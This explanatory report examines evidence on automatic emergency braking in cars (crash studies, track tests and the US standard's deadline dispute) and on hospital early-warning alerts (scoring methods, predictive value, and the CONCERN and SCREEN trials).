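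The systems seem to be getting better. PARTS's summary reports that effectiveness rose from 44 to 53 per cent with newer generations of the technology. Its detailed results show a slightly smaller rise, from 45.5 per cent for 2015–2017 cars to 51.6 per cent for 2021–2023 cars.

### How the study compared the cars

Cars with and without automatic emergency braking differ in how far, where and when people drive them, and police reports don't record mileage. PARTS therefore used *quasi-induced exposure*, which estimates how much each group of cars is on the road from a type of crash that the braking system should not affect. PARTS used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind.

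An invented example shows how it works:

| | Ran into the car in front | Was hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with the brake | 300 | 600 | 0.5 |
| Cars without the brake | 400 | 400 | 1.0 |

The first column shows a quarter fewer crashes for cars with the brake, 300 instead of 400. These cars were also hit from behind 50 per cent more often, which suggests that they spent that much more time in traffic. Relative to this exposure, they ran into other cars half as often. The *odds ratio* is 0.5 divided by 1.0, or 0.5, and subtracting it from 1 gives an effectiveness of 50 per cent.

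PARTS did this with a regression that also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. Newer cars needed a further correction because they crash less even without automatic emergency braking, and by 2020 so many had it that few cars without it remained for comparison. MITRE measured how crash rates fell from year to year among older cars without it, assumed this trend had continued, and subtracted it.

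The method depends on automatic braking not changing how often a car is hit from behind. That may not be quite true, since a car that brakes hard and unexpectedly can surprise the driver following it. Extra rear impacts would make automatic braking look more effective than it is. If they raised the 600 in the example to 660, the calculation would give 55 per cent when the true figure was 50. PARTS cites a comparison with actual mileage that supports this method, so the distortion is probably not large.

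The study's data also showed only which cars had left the factory with the system, not whether it was on at the time of the crash. The 49 per cent figure therefore includes any cars whose owners had switched the system off, and a working system may prevent somewhat more crashes. People who buy cars with the system may be more careful drivers than average, and the study could not fully separate that effect from the system's own.

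Every car with automatic emergency braking also had a forward collision warning, so the 49 per cent reduction is the combined effect of both and does not show how many crashes drivers avoided because of the warning. PARTS's lane results weakly suggest that automatic intervention matters. Cars that only warned of drifting out of the lane had 2 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes off the road, which could easily be chance, while cars that also steered back had about 5 per cent fewer. But the uncertainty intervals for the two estimates overlap, and lane-keeping is a different problem from braking.

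Despite these doubts, automatic emergency braking probably does prevent a large share of rear-end crashes. NHTSA cites an earlier IIHS estimate of a 50 per cent reduction. The benefit persists across age groups, road types and weather, though PARTS found it was smaller in bad weather, on roads that were not dry, in the dark, for older drivers and for full-size pickup trucks. Longer stopping distances on wet roads explain at least part of the smaller benefit.

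### Why the pedestrian results disagree

Automatic emergency braking has its worst record in pedestrian crashes, where it could save the most lives. In the 2019 figures that NHTSA uses, pedestrian deaths in the United States outnumbered deaths in rear-end crashes by more than three to one.

PARTS found that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 8.5 per cent (interval 3.6 to 13.2). The figure covers pedestrians, cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, and counts only crashes with at least a possible injury. For crashes with fatal or serious injuries, the estimated reduction was 10.0 per cent, but this estimate is less certain (interval 1.5 to 17.8).

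Three years earlier, IIHS had found that pedestrian AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent. Its researcher Jessica Cicchino compared nearly 1,500 crashes among cars from model years 2017 to 2020, matching identical models with and without the feature and adjusting for headlight quality. For about 650 of the crashes, she also knew the lighting, the speed limit and what the car was doing. Pedestrian AEB cut the odds of a crash by 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent under street lights. She found no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning.

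The gap between 8.5 and 27 per cent has no settled explanation. Crash severity does not explain it, because IIHS found a larger effect, 30 per cent, when it counted only injury crashes. Including cyclists may have lowered PARTS's figure, since systems that recognise pedestrians don't necessarily recognise bicycles. The comparison crash may also matter, because being hit from behind happens mostly in dense traffic. It suits rear-end crashes well but may be a poor measure of how often a car meets pedestrians. IIHS compared like with like more closely, but it had less than a tenth as many crashes, so its estimate is less precise. The evidence suggests that AEB prevents some pedestrian crashes, probably well under a third.

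In track tests, AAA drove four cars at a mannequin at 40 km/h in the dark, with low beams on and no street lights. In 2019, its test cars hit the mannequin in all 16 runs and gave no warning. In 2025, newer versions of the same models avoided it in 12 of 20 runs.

Results varied widely around that average. The Camry avoided the mannequin in all five runs, the Tesla in four, the Accord in two and a Chevrolet Malibu in one. Each car had only five runs, so one different outcome would change its score by 20 percentage points. Four models are also too few to represent the whole market, and AAA did not weight them by sales.

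AAA's 60 per cent can't be compared directly with the 8.5 or 27 per cent. It describes new cars in one situation, where the pedestrian walks straight across in clear view and the car is going slowly enough to stop in 7 metres. Real crashes also involve older cars, rain, bends, higher speeds, turning vehicles and people who step out from behind a van. The test does show that IIHS's finding of no reduction on unlit roads may already be out of date for some new cars. Crash data take years to reflect such changes, because researchers need enough crashes involving the new cars.

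### What a pedestrian is wearing

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, report that reflective clothing, which makes people easier for drivers to see, sometimes made them harder for a camera to detect. IIHS tested three SUVs with a mannequin on a dark crosswalk and varied the lighting there. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints. The strips move with the limbs, which helps drivers recognise a walking person.

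The three cars hit the mannequin in 59 per cent of 167 trials overall. The Subaru hit it in 2 per cent of its trials, the Honda in 84 per cent and the Mazda in 88 per cent. The Honda and the Mazda sometimes slowed for a mannequin in plain black, but neither slowed for one in the reflective strips at any level of lighting. The Honda did not respond to the running jacket either.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the figure into separate bright pieces that no longer looked like a person. They also suspect that the standard mannequins encourage carmakers to build systems that recognise mannequins. Their study is a small preprint, but AAA got a similar result at night with another Honda, the Accord. It did not respond in any of five runs when the mannequin wore the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers use. In the same night tests, the Malibu did better with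 that clothing than without it, and the Camry avoided the mannequin every time in either outfit.

The Tesla did well at night but failed in the easier daylight test, with the mannequin in ordinary clothes. It warned the driver in all five runs but never applied its emergency brake. In three runs it missed the mannequin by roughly 20 centimetres, only because it slowed when the driver lifted off the accelerator. In the other two it hit the mannequin at about 26 km/h.

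### False activations on the road

None of these studies counted how often cars brake when there is no hazard. PARTS used police reports of crashes, which don't include false activations that cause no crash. The benefits of emergency braking are therefore far better measured than this drawback.

Most of the public information about braking without an obstacle comes from complaints. NHTSA opened its investigation of certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after the 18 complaints described earlier, and the investigation was still active when Land Line reported on it in late 2026. The complaints are enough to show that the fault occurs, but not how common it is, because nobody has published how many trucks and kilometres they came from, and many drivers never complain.

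Trucks are harder to brake well automatically than cars. Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, told a House committee in 2024 that load and vehicle type change how a truck must stop. For example, liquid shifts inside a tanker, while a trailer load of paper towels is light and stays put. His members have an interest in avoiding a mandate, but it is not disputed that load and vehicle type affect braking.

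Freightliner's trucks fall outside the standard for cars, which covers vehicles only up to a gross weight of 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds). A separate proposal, NHTSA and FMCSA's *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023), would require automatic emergency braking on heavier vehicles. According to Land Line, FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucking companies, had planned to publish a further version of that proposal in 2026.

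### What the US standard requires

The rule for cars and light trucks is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127). Congress ordered it in 2021. By then most carmakers were already fitting automatic emergency braking under a 2016 voluntary agreement, but NHTSA wanted a rule because the agreement covered only low speeds, and most deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds, above 40 km/h.

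Under the standard, a car must warn the driver and brake for a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for a pedestrian between 10 and 73 km/h. eCFR also lists track tests in which the car must not touch the target at all:

| Target | Highest test speed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car, no help from the driver | 80 km/h | Daylight |
| Stopped car, driver also brakes | 100 km/h | Daylight |
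| Adult crossing the road | 60 km/h | Daylight; also dark in one version |
| Adult standing in the road | 55 km/h | Daylight and dark |
| Adult walking along the road | 65 km/h | Daylight and dark |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 50 km/h | Daylight |

Further tests use a car ahead that is moving slowly or braking. For tests in the dark, the car being tested has to pass with its low beams on and again with its high beams on.

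The rule requires cars to avoid a crash at up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h (62 mph) when the driver is also braking, a condition that accounts of the rule often omit. In the 100 km/h test, the driver brakes at 0.4 g, a moderate effort that would take about 98 metres to stop the car on its own, and the system must add the rest of the braking. Setting a higher speed for this case is sensible because a driver who is already braking has confirmed that the hazard is real.

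In the child test, the spacing of the parked cars means the child may come into view only about 1.6 seconds before impact. At 50 km/h, the car needs to start braking 0.8 seconds before impact, so it has about 0.8 seconds to detect the child, identify it as a person and decide whether to brake.

Two more tests check for false activations. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and then between two parked cars. It fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. Braking at 0.25 g for one second slows the car by about 9 km/h, so the limit allows noticeable braking but not an emergency stop.

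These tests leave out the situations that truckers complain about. The test track must be straight, dry and free of overhead structures, so no car encounters the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend. A car could pass both tests and still brake at shadows after it is sold. NHTSA would then have to find the problem through complaints and investigations, as it is doing with Freightliner.

The standard also requires a warning light when the system is faulty or a sensor is blocked, and it limits how far carmakers may let drivers switch off automatic braking.

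### The dispute over the deadline

NHTSA issued the automatic emergency braking standard in May 2024 and gave large carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and the small manufacturer Scuderia Cameron Glickenhaus (NHTSA, 2025). In November 2024, NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in the test with the hidden child, and rejected most of their requests.

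The Alliance sued in January 2025. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court paused the case the following month at the request of the new administration, which wanted to review the rule.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline by two years, to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers to 2032. This is only a proposal, so carmakers still have to comply by September 2029 until NHTSA issues a final rule. Land Line nevertheless wrote that the agency "is extending" the deadline, and a FenderBender headline said the mandate had been extended, although the article mentions a notice of proposed rulemaking.

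NHTSA says that automatic emergency braking "has not progressed as much as expected". The trade publication CollisionWeek reports that the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 cars found problems at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA fears that carmakers could be unable to certify some models, which would make them illegal to sell. The agency sounded more confident in 2024, when it noted that many cars from 2019 and 2020 could repeatedly avoid both a vehicle and a mannequin, even above the test speeds of the time. The two statements can both be true, because certifying that a car will pass at any speed in the required range, by day and in the dark, is harder than passing many test runs.

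The carmakers object to the standard as well as its date. According to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report published in French by Boursorama, the Alliance considers the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology and singles out the 100 km/h requirement as unrealistic. Its head, John Bozzella, welcomed the delay but also wants substantial changes. He predicts that without them, cars will brake erratically and confuse their drivers, and manufacturers may withdraw some models.

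This policy argument rests on the trade-off between early braking and false activations. It has some merit at high speed, where a car must start braking while the driver could still steer away. It would be stronger if carmakers published how often their current systems brake unnecessarily. In its notice, NHTSA asks for evidence about the dangers of unexpected braking, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

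CollisionWeek reports that safety advocates call the proposal an unnecessary delay. The 20 companies in the voluntary 2016 agreement had fitted automatic emergency braking to at least 95 per cent of their cars by the end of 2023, but critics of the voluntary approach say only regulation can guarantee that the brakes work well.

NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million a year. The PARTS figures can't replace this estimate because they describe brakes that carmakers fitted without the mandate. The importance of the deadline depends on how much protection the stricter requirements would add, mainly at higher speeds and at night.

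If each year's new cars would save 362 lives, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 700 more deaths. That assumes that carmakers could have met the standard by 2029 and that they will improve nothing before 2031 unless forced to. AAA's results are evidence against the second assumption, since cars went from avoiding no pedestrians at night to avoiding more than half within six years, before any deadline applied. The results are mixed on the first assumption. The Camry passed every night run at 40 km/h, so the task is feasible at that speed, but the other three cars did not pass reliably, and the standard requires braking for the same kind of pedestrian at up to 60 km/h.

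## How do clinical early-warning alerts work, and do they save lives?

A hospital early-warning alert can help a patient only if somebody responds to it. Two large randomised trials published in 2025 reported 36 per cent and 15 per cent fewer deaths with alerts, after statistical adjustment. However, the trial with the larger effect counted only some of the deaths, and the other found no difference before adjustment. Alerts probably prevent deaths in hospitals that respond to them well, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

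### From a measurement to a treatment

Consider a man who develops pneumonia a few days after an operation. Ward patients often have abnormal vital signs for about 24 hours before they die or move to intensive care, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, and staff sometimes overlook them. For an alert to help this man, all of these things have to happen:

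1. Somebody measures his breathing, pulse and blood pressure, and the values reach his electronic record.
2. Software combines them into a risk score.
3. The score crosses the threshold that the hospital has chosen.
4. The software displays or sends an alert.
5. A person who can act on the alert sees it.
6. That person examines him and works out what is wrong.
7. He gets an effective treatment earlier than he otherwise would have.

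If each step worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 48 per cent of the time. Better software improves only a few of the steps. Medical researchers call the detecting part of the chain the *afferent limb* and the responding part, often a rapid response team, the *efferent limb*.

Even the first step is unreliable. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that measurements and laboratory results often reach the record late or inconsistently. The software may therefore be scoring the man's condition from several hours ago. The last step is easy to overlook. If doctors are already treating him for pneumonia, a correct alert about him improves the system's positive predictive value but makes no difference to him.

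### Points scores and learned models

The simplest way to calculate risk is a points score. Experts choose a few measurements and decide how many points each abnormal value deserves. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, note that British hospitals must have a policy for escalating care based on such a score. The National Health Service in England uses NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, for adults. The man with pneumonia might score as follows:

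| Measurement | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 a minute | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

A total of 5 or 6 triggers an urgent review, and 7 or more triggers an emergency assessment. None of the man's values is alarming by itself, but together they reach the emergency level. A nurse can add the points on paper and see where they came from.

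NEWS2's simplicity has drawbacks. A rise in breathing rate from 20 to 21 breaths a minute adds two points, although the patient has hardly changed. The score also leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, and it produces many false alarms.

Developers build a learned model by running an algorithm on the records of thousands of past hospital stays, including what happened to each patient. The algorithm finds combinations of values that tended to come before a patient got worse. One common method builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it. Such a model can treat a pulse of 112 differently in a young patient with a fever and in an old one with failing kidneys. But staff can't check its arithmetic by hand, and it may rely on patterns specific to the hospital that supplied the records.

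Learned models have done somewhat better than points scores in direct comparisons. *MultiCardioNet*, a paper on predicting heart problems in intensive care, summarises a review by Linnen and colleagues of six studies that compared the two. The measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who deteriorates gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The learned and statistical models averaged 0.80 and the points scores 0.73. Staff had to examine 4.9 patients to find one real case with the models, and 7.1 with the points scores.

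This saves a useful amount of effort, but not with every product. In the comparison of six scores described earlier, Epic's learned score gave much less warning than an older score that needs no computer.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate. An alert with 80 per cent sensitivity catches 16 of them and misses 4. With 90 per cent specificity, it also raises false alarms for 98 of the other 980 patients. Staff therefore get 114 alerts, of which 16 are correct, giving a positive predictive value of 14 per cent.

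As with Stanford's alert, most of the alerts are wrong because so few patients deteriorate. Here the patients who will stay well outnumber the others by 49 to 1. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The *base rate* is the share of patients who will deteriorate, here 2 per cent. If the hospital used the same software on a unit where 10 per cent of patients deteriorate, it would produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones per 1,000 patients, and the positive predictive value would rise to 47 per cent. On a ward where only 0.5 per cent deteriorate, it would fall to 4 per cent. A hospital therefore can't rely on a positive predictive value that a vendor measured among sicker patients.

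The table shows how moving the threshold would change the results on the original ward, where 20 of the 1,000 patients are real cases. The sensitivities and specificities are invented but plausible.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 95% | 13 | 49 | 7 | 21% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
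| Low | 95% | 70% | 19 | 294 | 1 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches three more patients but adds 49 false alarms, or about 16 for each extra patient. Lowering it from middle to low catches another three, but adds about 65 false alarms for each. The best setting depends on how bad a miss is, how long a check takes, and how many checks the staff can do before they start to ignore the alerts.

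A positive predictive value of 14 per cent may be acceptable for a ward alert, though it would be unacceptable for an emergency brake, because the car would brake unnecessarily six times out of seven. If a nurse needs five minutes for each check, the 98 false alarms take about eight hours of work, while the correct alerts give staff an early look at 16 patients who are about to get worse. But this calculation counts each patient once, and software that recalculates a score every 15 minutes can raise repeated alerts about the same patient.

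### CONCERN, a model built on what nurses do

When nurses notice small changes in a patient, such as a paler face or slight confusion, they enter them in the electronic record, where colleagues rarely look, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. With a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front.

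The CONCERN system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) estimates how worried nurses are about a patient from what they do. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who checks a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward requires it only every six. A nurse may also withhold a dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because a patient's pulse, normally about 90, has dropped to 60. Every hour, the software analyses records of such actions from the previous 24 hours, including whether nurses acted at unusual times, and rates the patient green, yellow or red.

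Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the CONCERN system at four hospitals in the northeastern United States. They had trained the model on 217,166 earlier hospital stays. A computer randomly assigned 37 hospital units to display the system's colours and 37 to continue as usual. The colour appeared beside the patient's name in the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in, without interrupting them. The hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to a deteriorating patient.

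The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022. Rossetti and colleagues excluded very short stays and patients who were receiving only comfort care or had a do-not-resuscitate order, which left 60,893 hospital stays. The table's figures come from the preprint; the final paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. *Sepsis* is a life-threatening reaction to an infection.

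| Outcome | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 35.6% lower risk |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 7.5% lower risk |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | No clear difference |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 8.6% shorter |

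NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, calculates from the death rates that a hospital would need to use the system for 250 stays to prevent one death. The preprint's summary reports an 11.2 per cent reduction in length of stay, but the averages in the preprint differ by 14.8 hours, or 8.6 per cent. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a reduction of more than half a day, which is consistent with either figure.

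The rise in transfers to intensive care may be part of how the system works. Rossetti and colleagues argue that patients who move early get treatment while it can still change the outcome. Hospitals need enough beds for these transfers, and Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the medical digest JournalFeed, advises them to expand intensive care before they adopt such a system.

### Why 42 per cent became 36

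A death rate of 0.55 per cent is 42 per cent lower than one of 0.95 per cent, yet the trial's headline reduction is 35.6 per cent. Adjusting for age and illness explains hardly any of this gap, because the estimate was already 36.4 per cent before the adjustment.

Most of the gap comes from how long patients stayed. The headline figure is based on a *hazard ratio*, which compares the risk of dying at any given moment among patients who are still in hospital. Patients on CONCERN units went home sooner, so they had less time in which to die there. A rough calculation multiplies the number of stays by their average length:

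- With CONCERN, 181 deaths in about 217,000 patient-days is 0.83 deaths per 1,000 days.
- With usual care, 265 deaths in about 201,000 patient-days is 1.32 deaths per 1,000 days.

The first rate is 37 per cent lower, close to the 36.4 per cent from the full statistical model. Adjusting for age, sex, race, ethnicity, other illnesses, hospital system and time in intensive care changes the estimate only slightly, to 35.6 per cent.

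The 42 per cent figure refers to how many stays ended in death, and the 36 per cent figure refers to the risk of death per day in hospital. Neither includes deaths after patients went home. Readmissions within 30 days were about equal in the two groups, which is some evidence that the shorter stays weren't simply the result of discharging patients too early.

### Deaths that the trial did not count

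A more serious concern is that the table leaves out some deaths. Rossetti and colleagues followed each patient only until the first serious event (death, sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care). A patient who developed sepsis on Monday and died on Thursday therefore appears under sepsis but not under deaths. The counts for these events, plus the patients who went home without any of them, add up exactly to the number of stays in each group.

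The death figures therefore exclude any deaths among the 2,089 patients on CONCERN units and 2,083 in usual care who had another event first. These patients were among the sickest in the trial and probably accounted for many of the hospital deaths.

This could exaggerate the benefit. If an alert leads staff to move a dying patient to intensive care, and the patient dies there the next day, the table counts a transfer instead of a death. The extra transfers are unlikely to explain the whole result, because in the raw counts they rose by about 2 per 1,000 stays while deaths fell by 4 per 1,000, and many patients survive intensive care. But comparing all deaths in hospital, including those after a transfer, would be a much better test of whether the system saves lives.

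### What randomising wards can show

Rossetti and colleagues randomised whole units instead of individual patients. This design, called *cluster randomisation*, suits a tool that changes how staff work, because if half the patients on a ward had a coloured icon, the nurses might watch the other half differently too.

The units that got the display were chosen at random, so the best-run wards couldn't volunteer for it. Both groups also worked through the same months of the pandemic, which makes comparing them much more reliable than comparing a hospital's death rate before and after it installs software.

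Still, randomly dividing 74 units is less likely to produce two similar groups than randomly dividing 60,893 patients. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units, compared with 9 in the CONCERN group, and its patients had slightly more long-term illness, averaging 3.5 against 3.1 on a standard index. The analysis adjusts for both differences and for the tendency of patients on the same unit to have similar outcomes, but not for unrecorded differences, such as an unusually good team on one ward.

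Patients also moved between units with and without the display. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. According to Rossetti, they dropped their planned ward-level analysis because of these moves and analysed individual stays instead. A patient whose care improved on a CONCERN unit could still benefit after moving to a usual-care unit, which would make the system look less effective than it is.

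Staff knew whether they had the display, and they had received presentations, pocket cards and posters about it. The trial therefore tested the software and this campaign together. Because nurses might change how they kept records once the software used them, the original plan allowed for a new version of the model every three months, but an interim check found no need to change the model.

### SCREEN, and a benefit that appears only after adjustment

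The SCREEN trial tested a much simpler alert in five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between October 2019 and July 2021. The software checked for three warning signs of sepsis: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. If at least two appeared within 12 hours, it alerted nurses and doctors and guided them through an assessment. Arabi and colleagues published the trial in *JAMA* in 2025, and Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* analyses it in detail.

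The trial had a *stepped-wedge* design. At first, the software recorded alerts on every ward, but nobody saw them. Every two or three months, it began showing alerts on another randomly chosen group of wards, until every ward had them. Hospitals like this design because every ward eventually gets the new tool. The drawback is that the data with alerts come mostly from later months than the data without them.

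On wards that showed alerts, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2 per cent) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1 per cent) on wards that hid them. After adjustment for time period and ward, the risk of death was 15 per cent lower with alerts (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 23 per cent).

It may seem suspicious that two equal death rates can hide a benefit, but it is quite possible. These invented figures show how:

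| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Early months | 87 deaths among 3,000 (2.9%) | 25 deaths among 1,000 (2.5%) |
| Later months, with sicker patients | 40 deaths among 1,000 (4.0%) | 102 deaths among 3,000 (3.4%) |
| Whole trial | 127 deaths among 4,000 (3.2%) | 127 deaths among 4,000 (3.2%) |

In each period, patients with alerts died about 15 per cent less often. The overall death rates were equal only because most patients with alerts came later, when all patients were more likely to die.

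Something like this happened in SCREEN. When alerts were showing, 11.8 per cent of patients had COVID-19 on admission, against 5.2 per cent when they were hidden. The share with a weakened immune system was also higher, at 22.7 per cent against 15.8. Adjustment was therefore necessary, but the whole estimated benefit depends on how well a statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic. Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as only moderate, partly for this reason.

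Some outcomes were worse with alerts even after adjustment. The odds of an emergency call for a cardiac arrest or similar collapse were 24 per cent higher, and the odds of starting dialysis were 20 per cent higher. Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics, were also more common. But fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, and fewer picked up resistant bacteria. The fall in deaths is also an adjusted result, so these harms deserve to be taken equally seriously.

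SCREEN is also unusual in showing how far patients got along the chain from alert to treatment. Among the 4,299 patients who triggered a visible alert:

- Nurses acknowledged it for 73 per cent and doctors for 72 per cent.
- 14 per cent had a blood test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, within 12 hours. Among patients with hidden alerts, 10 per cent did.
- 14 per cent got intravenous fluids within 12 hours, against 7 per cent with hidden alerts.
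- 81 per cent started new antibiotics at some point during their ward stay, against 72 per cent.

No nurse acknowledged the alert for more than a quarter of the alerted patients, and an acknowledgement doesn't prove that anyone examined the patient. Treatment after an alert differed only modestly from treatment without one. Many of the alerted patients may not have had sepsis, or may already have been receiving care for it.

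### What came before the 2025 trials

Earlier evidence is extensive but weak. *Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad and Chia, 2025) combined results from 18 studies, with 349,818 patients, of alerts that notify somebody besides the patient's own nurse. Only two of the studies were randomised, and fifteen compared a hospital before and after it introduced alerts. The search ended in April 2024, too early to include CONCERN or SCREEN.

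The pooled risk of death was 20 per cent lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent lower to 5 per cent higher. Cardiac arrests fell by 40 per cent. This result is clearer, but it comes from only two before-and-after studies. Chua and colleagues found no significant effect on unplanned moves to intensive care, and judged every study to have at least a moderate risk of bias.

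Before-and-after studies can't easily isolate the effect of alerts because hospitals rarely change one thing at a time. A hospital that installs alerts may also hire nurses or train staff, and a bad flu season may end during the study. Bonnici and colleagues warned in 2016 that such events could badly distort the results of these studies.

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, produced one of the most influential early results. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes software that sent alerts to nurses working remotely. These nurses reviewed the records of high-risk patients and contacted the hospital's rapid response team when necessary, which spared ward staff many false alarms. After adjustment, patients who reached the alert threshold had a 16 per cent lower risk of dying within 30 days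 than similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started the programme, though the hospitals were not assigned at random. Other hospitals have since adopted similar arrangements. At Duke University Hospital, software sends about nine notifications a day to the nurse in charge of the response team, according to DIHI, the university's institute for health innovation.

A year later, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis model that Epic had supplied to hundreds of hospitals. The model missed about two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, and only about 12 per cent of its alerts were right. Epic revised it in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The Michigan results show why hospitals should test a model on their own patients before relying on it. The study measured the model's accuracy, not deaths, so it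 doesn't show that the alerts harmed anyone.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), another sepsis alert, appeared to do much better in 2022. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they had received antibiotics. These patients died less often if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians may respond fastest when they have time or when the diagnosis is obvious, and either could affect survival. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, though no adjustment can fully replace random assignment.

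The same review covers two randomised trials of sepsis alerts in emergency departments, which found smaller and more immediate effects. In one, with 598 patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, instead of 22.5. In the other, in Thailand, the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60 to 68 per cent. The median wait fell by only four minutes, because the hospital already gave antibiotics quickly.

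### How much of the benefit comes from the prediction?

A 2026 study in *NEJM AI* shows how difficult it is to credit the software alone. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, the same score Stanford used, but sent the highest-risk alerts straight to rapid response teams. Mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent.

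The odds of death fell by 24 per cent, or by 18 per cent after adjustment for risk. The study compared patients before and after the change, so part of the remaining drop may have other causes. One could be the way patients were classed as "high-risk". If alerts lead nurses to take measurements more often, the software has more chances to detect a brief abnormal value, and patients who are less ill may enter the high-risk group. Their better survival would then lower the group's death rate even if the alerts saved nobody.

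Besides changing their software, the hospitals spent several years training clinicians and refining the alerts, and the share of high-risk stays with a call to the response team rose from 25.3 to 37.5 per cent. Stephen O'Mahony, one of the study's senior authors, attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

Stanford's results have the same limitation, since the score and the bedside meeting were introduced together. Gallo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares patients whose scores fell just below the alert threshold with those just above it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only the higher-scoring group triggers alerts. Among 9,938 patients on four general medical units, the alert reduced the combined risk of a response team call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

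The studies don't agree on which responses to an alert are a good sign. The Stanford study counted response team calls and transfers to intensive care as failures, and they fell. In the New Jersey study, calls rose and deaths fell. In the CONCERN trial, transfers to intensive care rose while recorded deaths fell. More transfers may mean that staff are rescuing patients earlier, or that alerts are sending patients to intensive care who don't need it. Deaths are easier to interpret, but the CONCERN trial counted only some of them.

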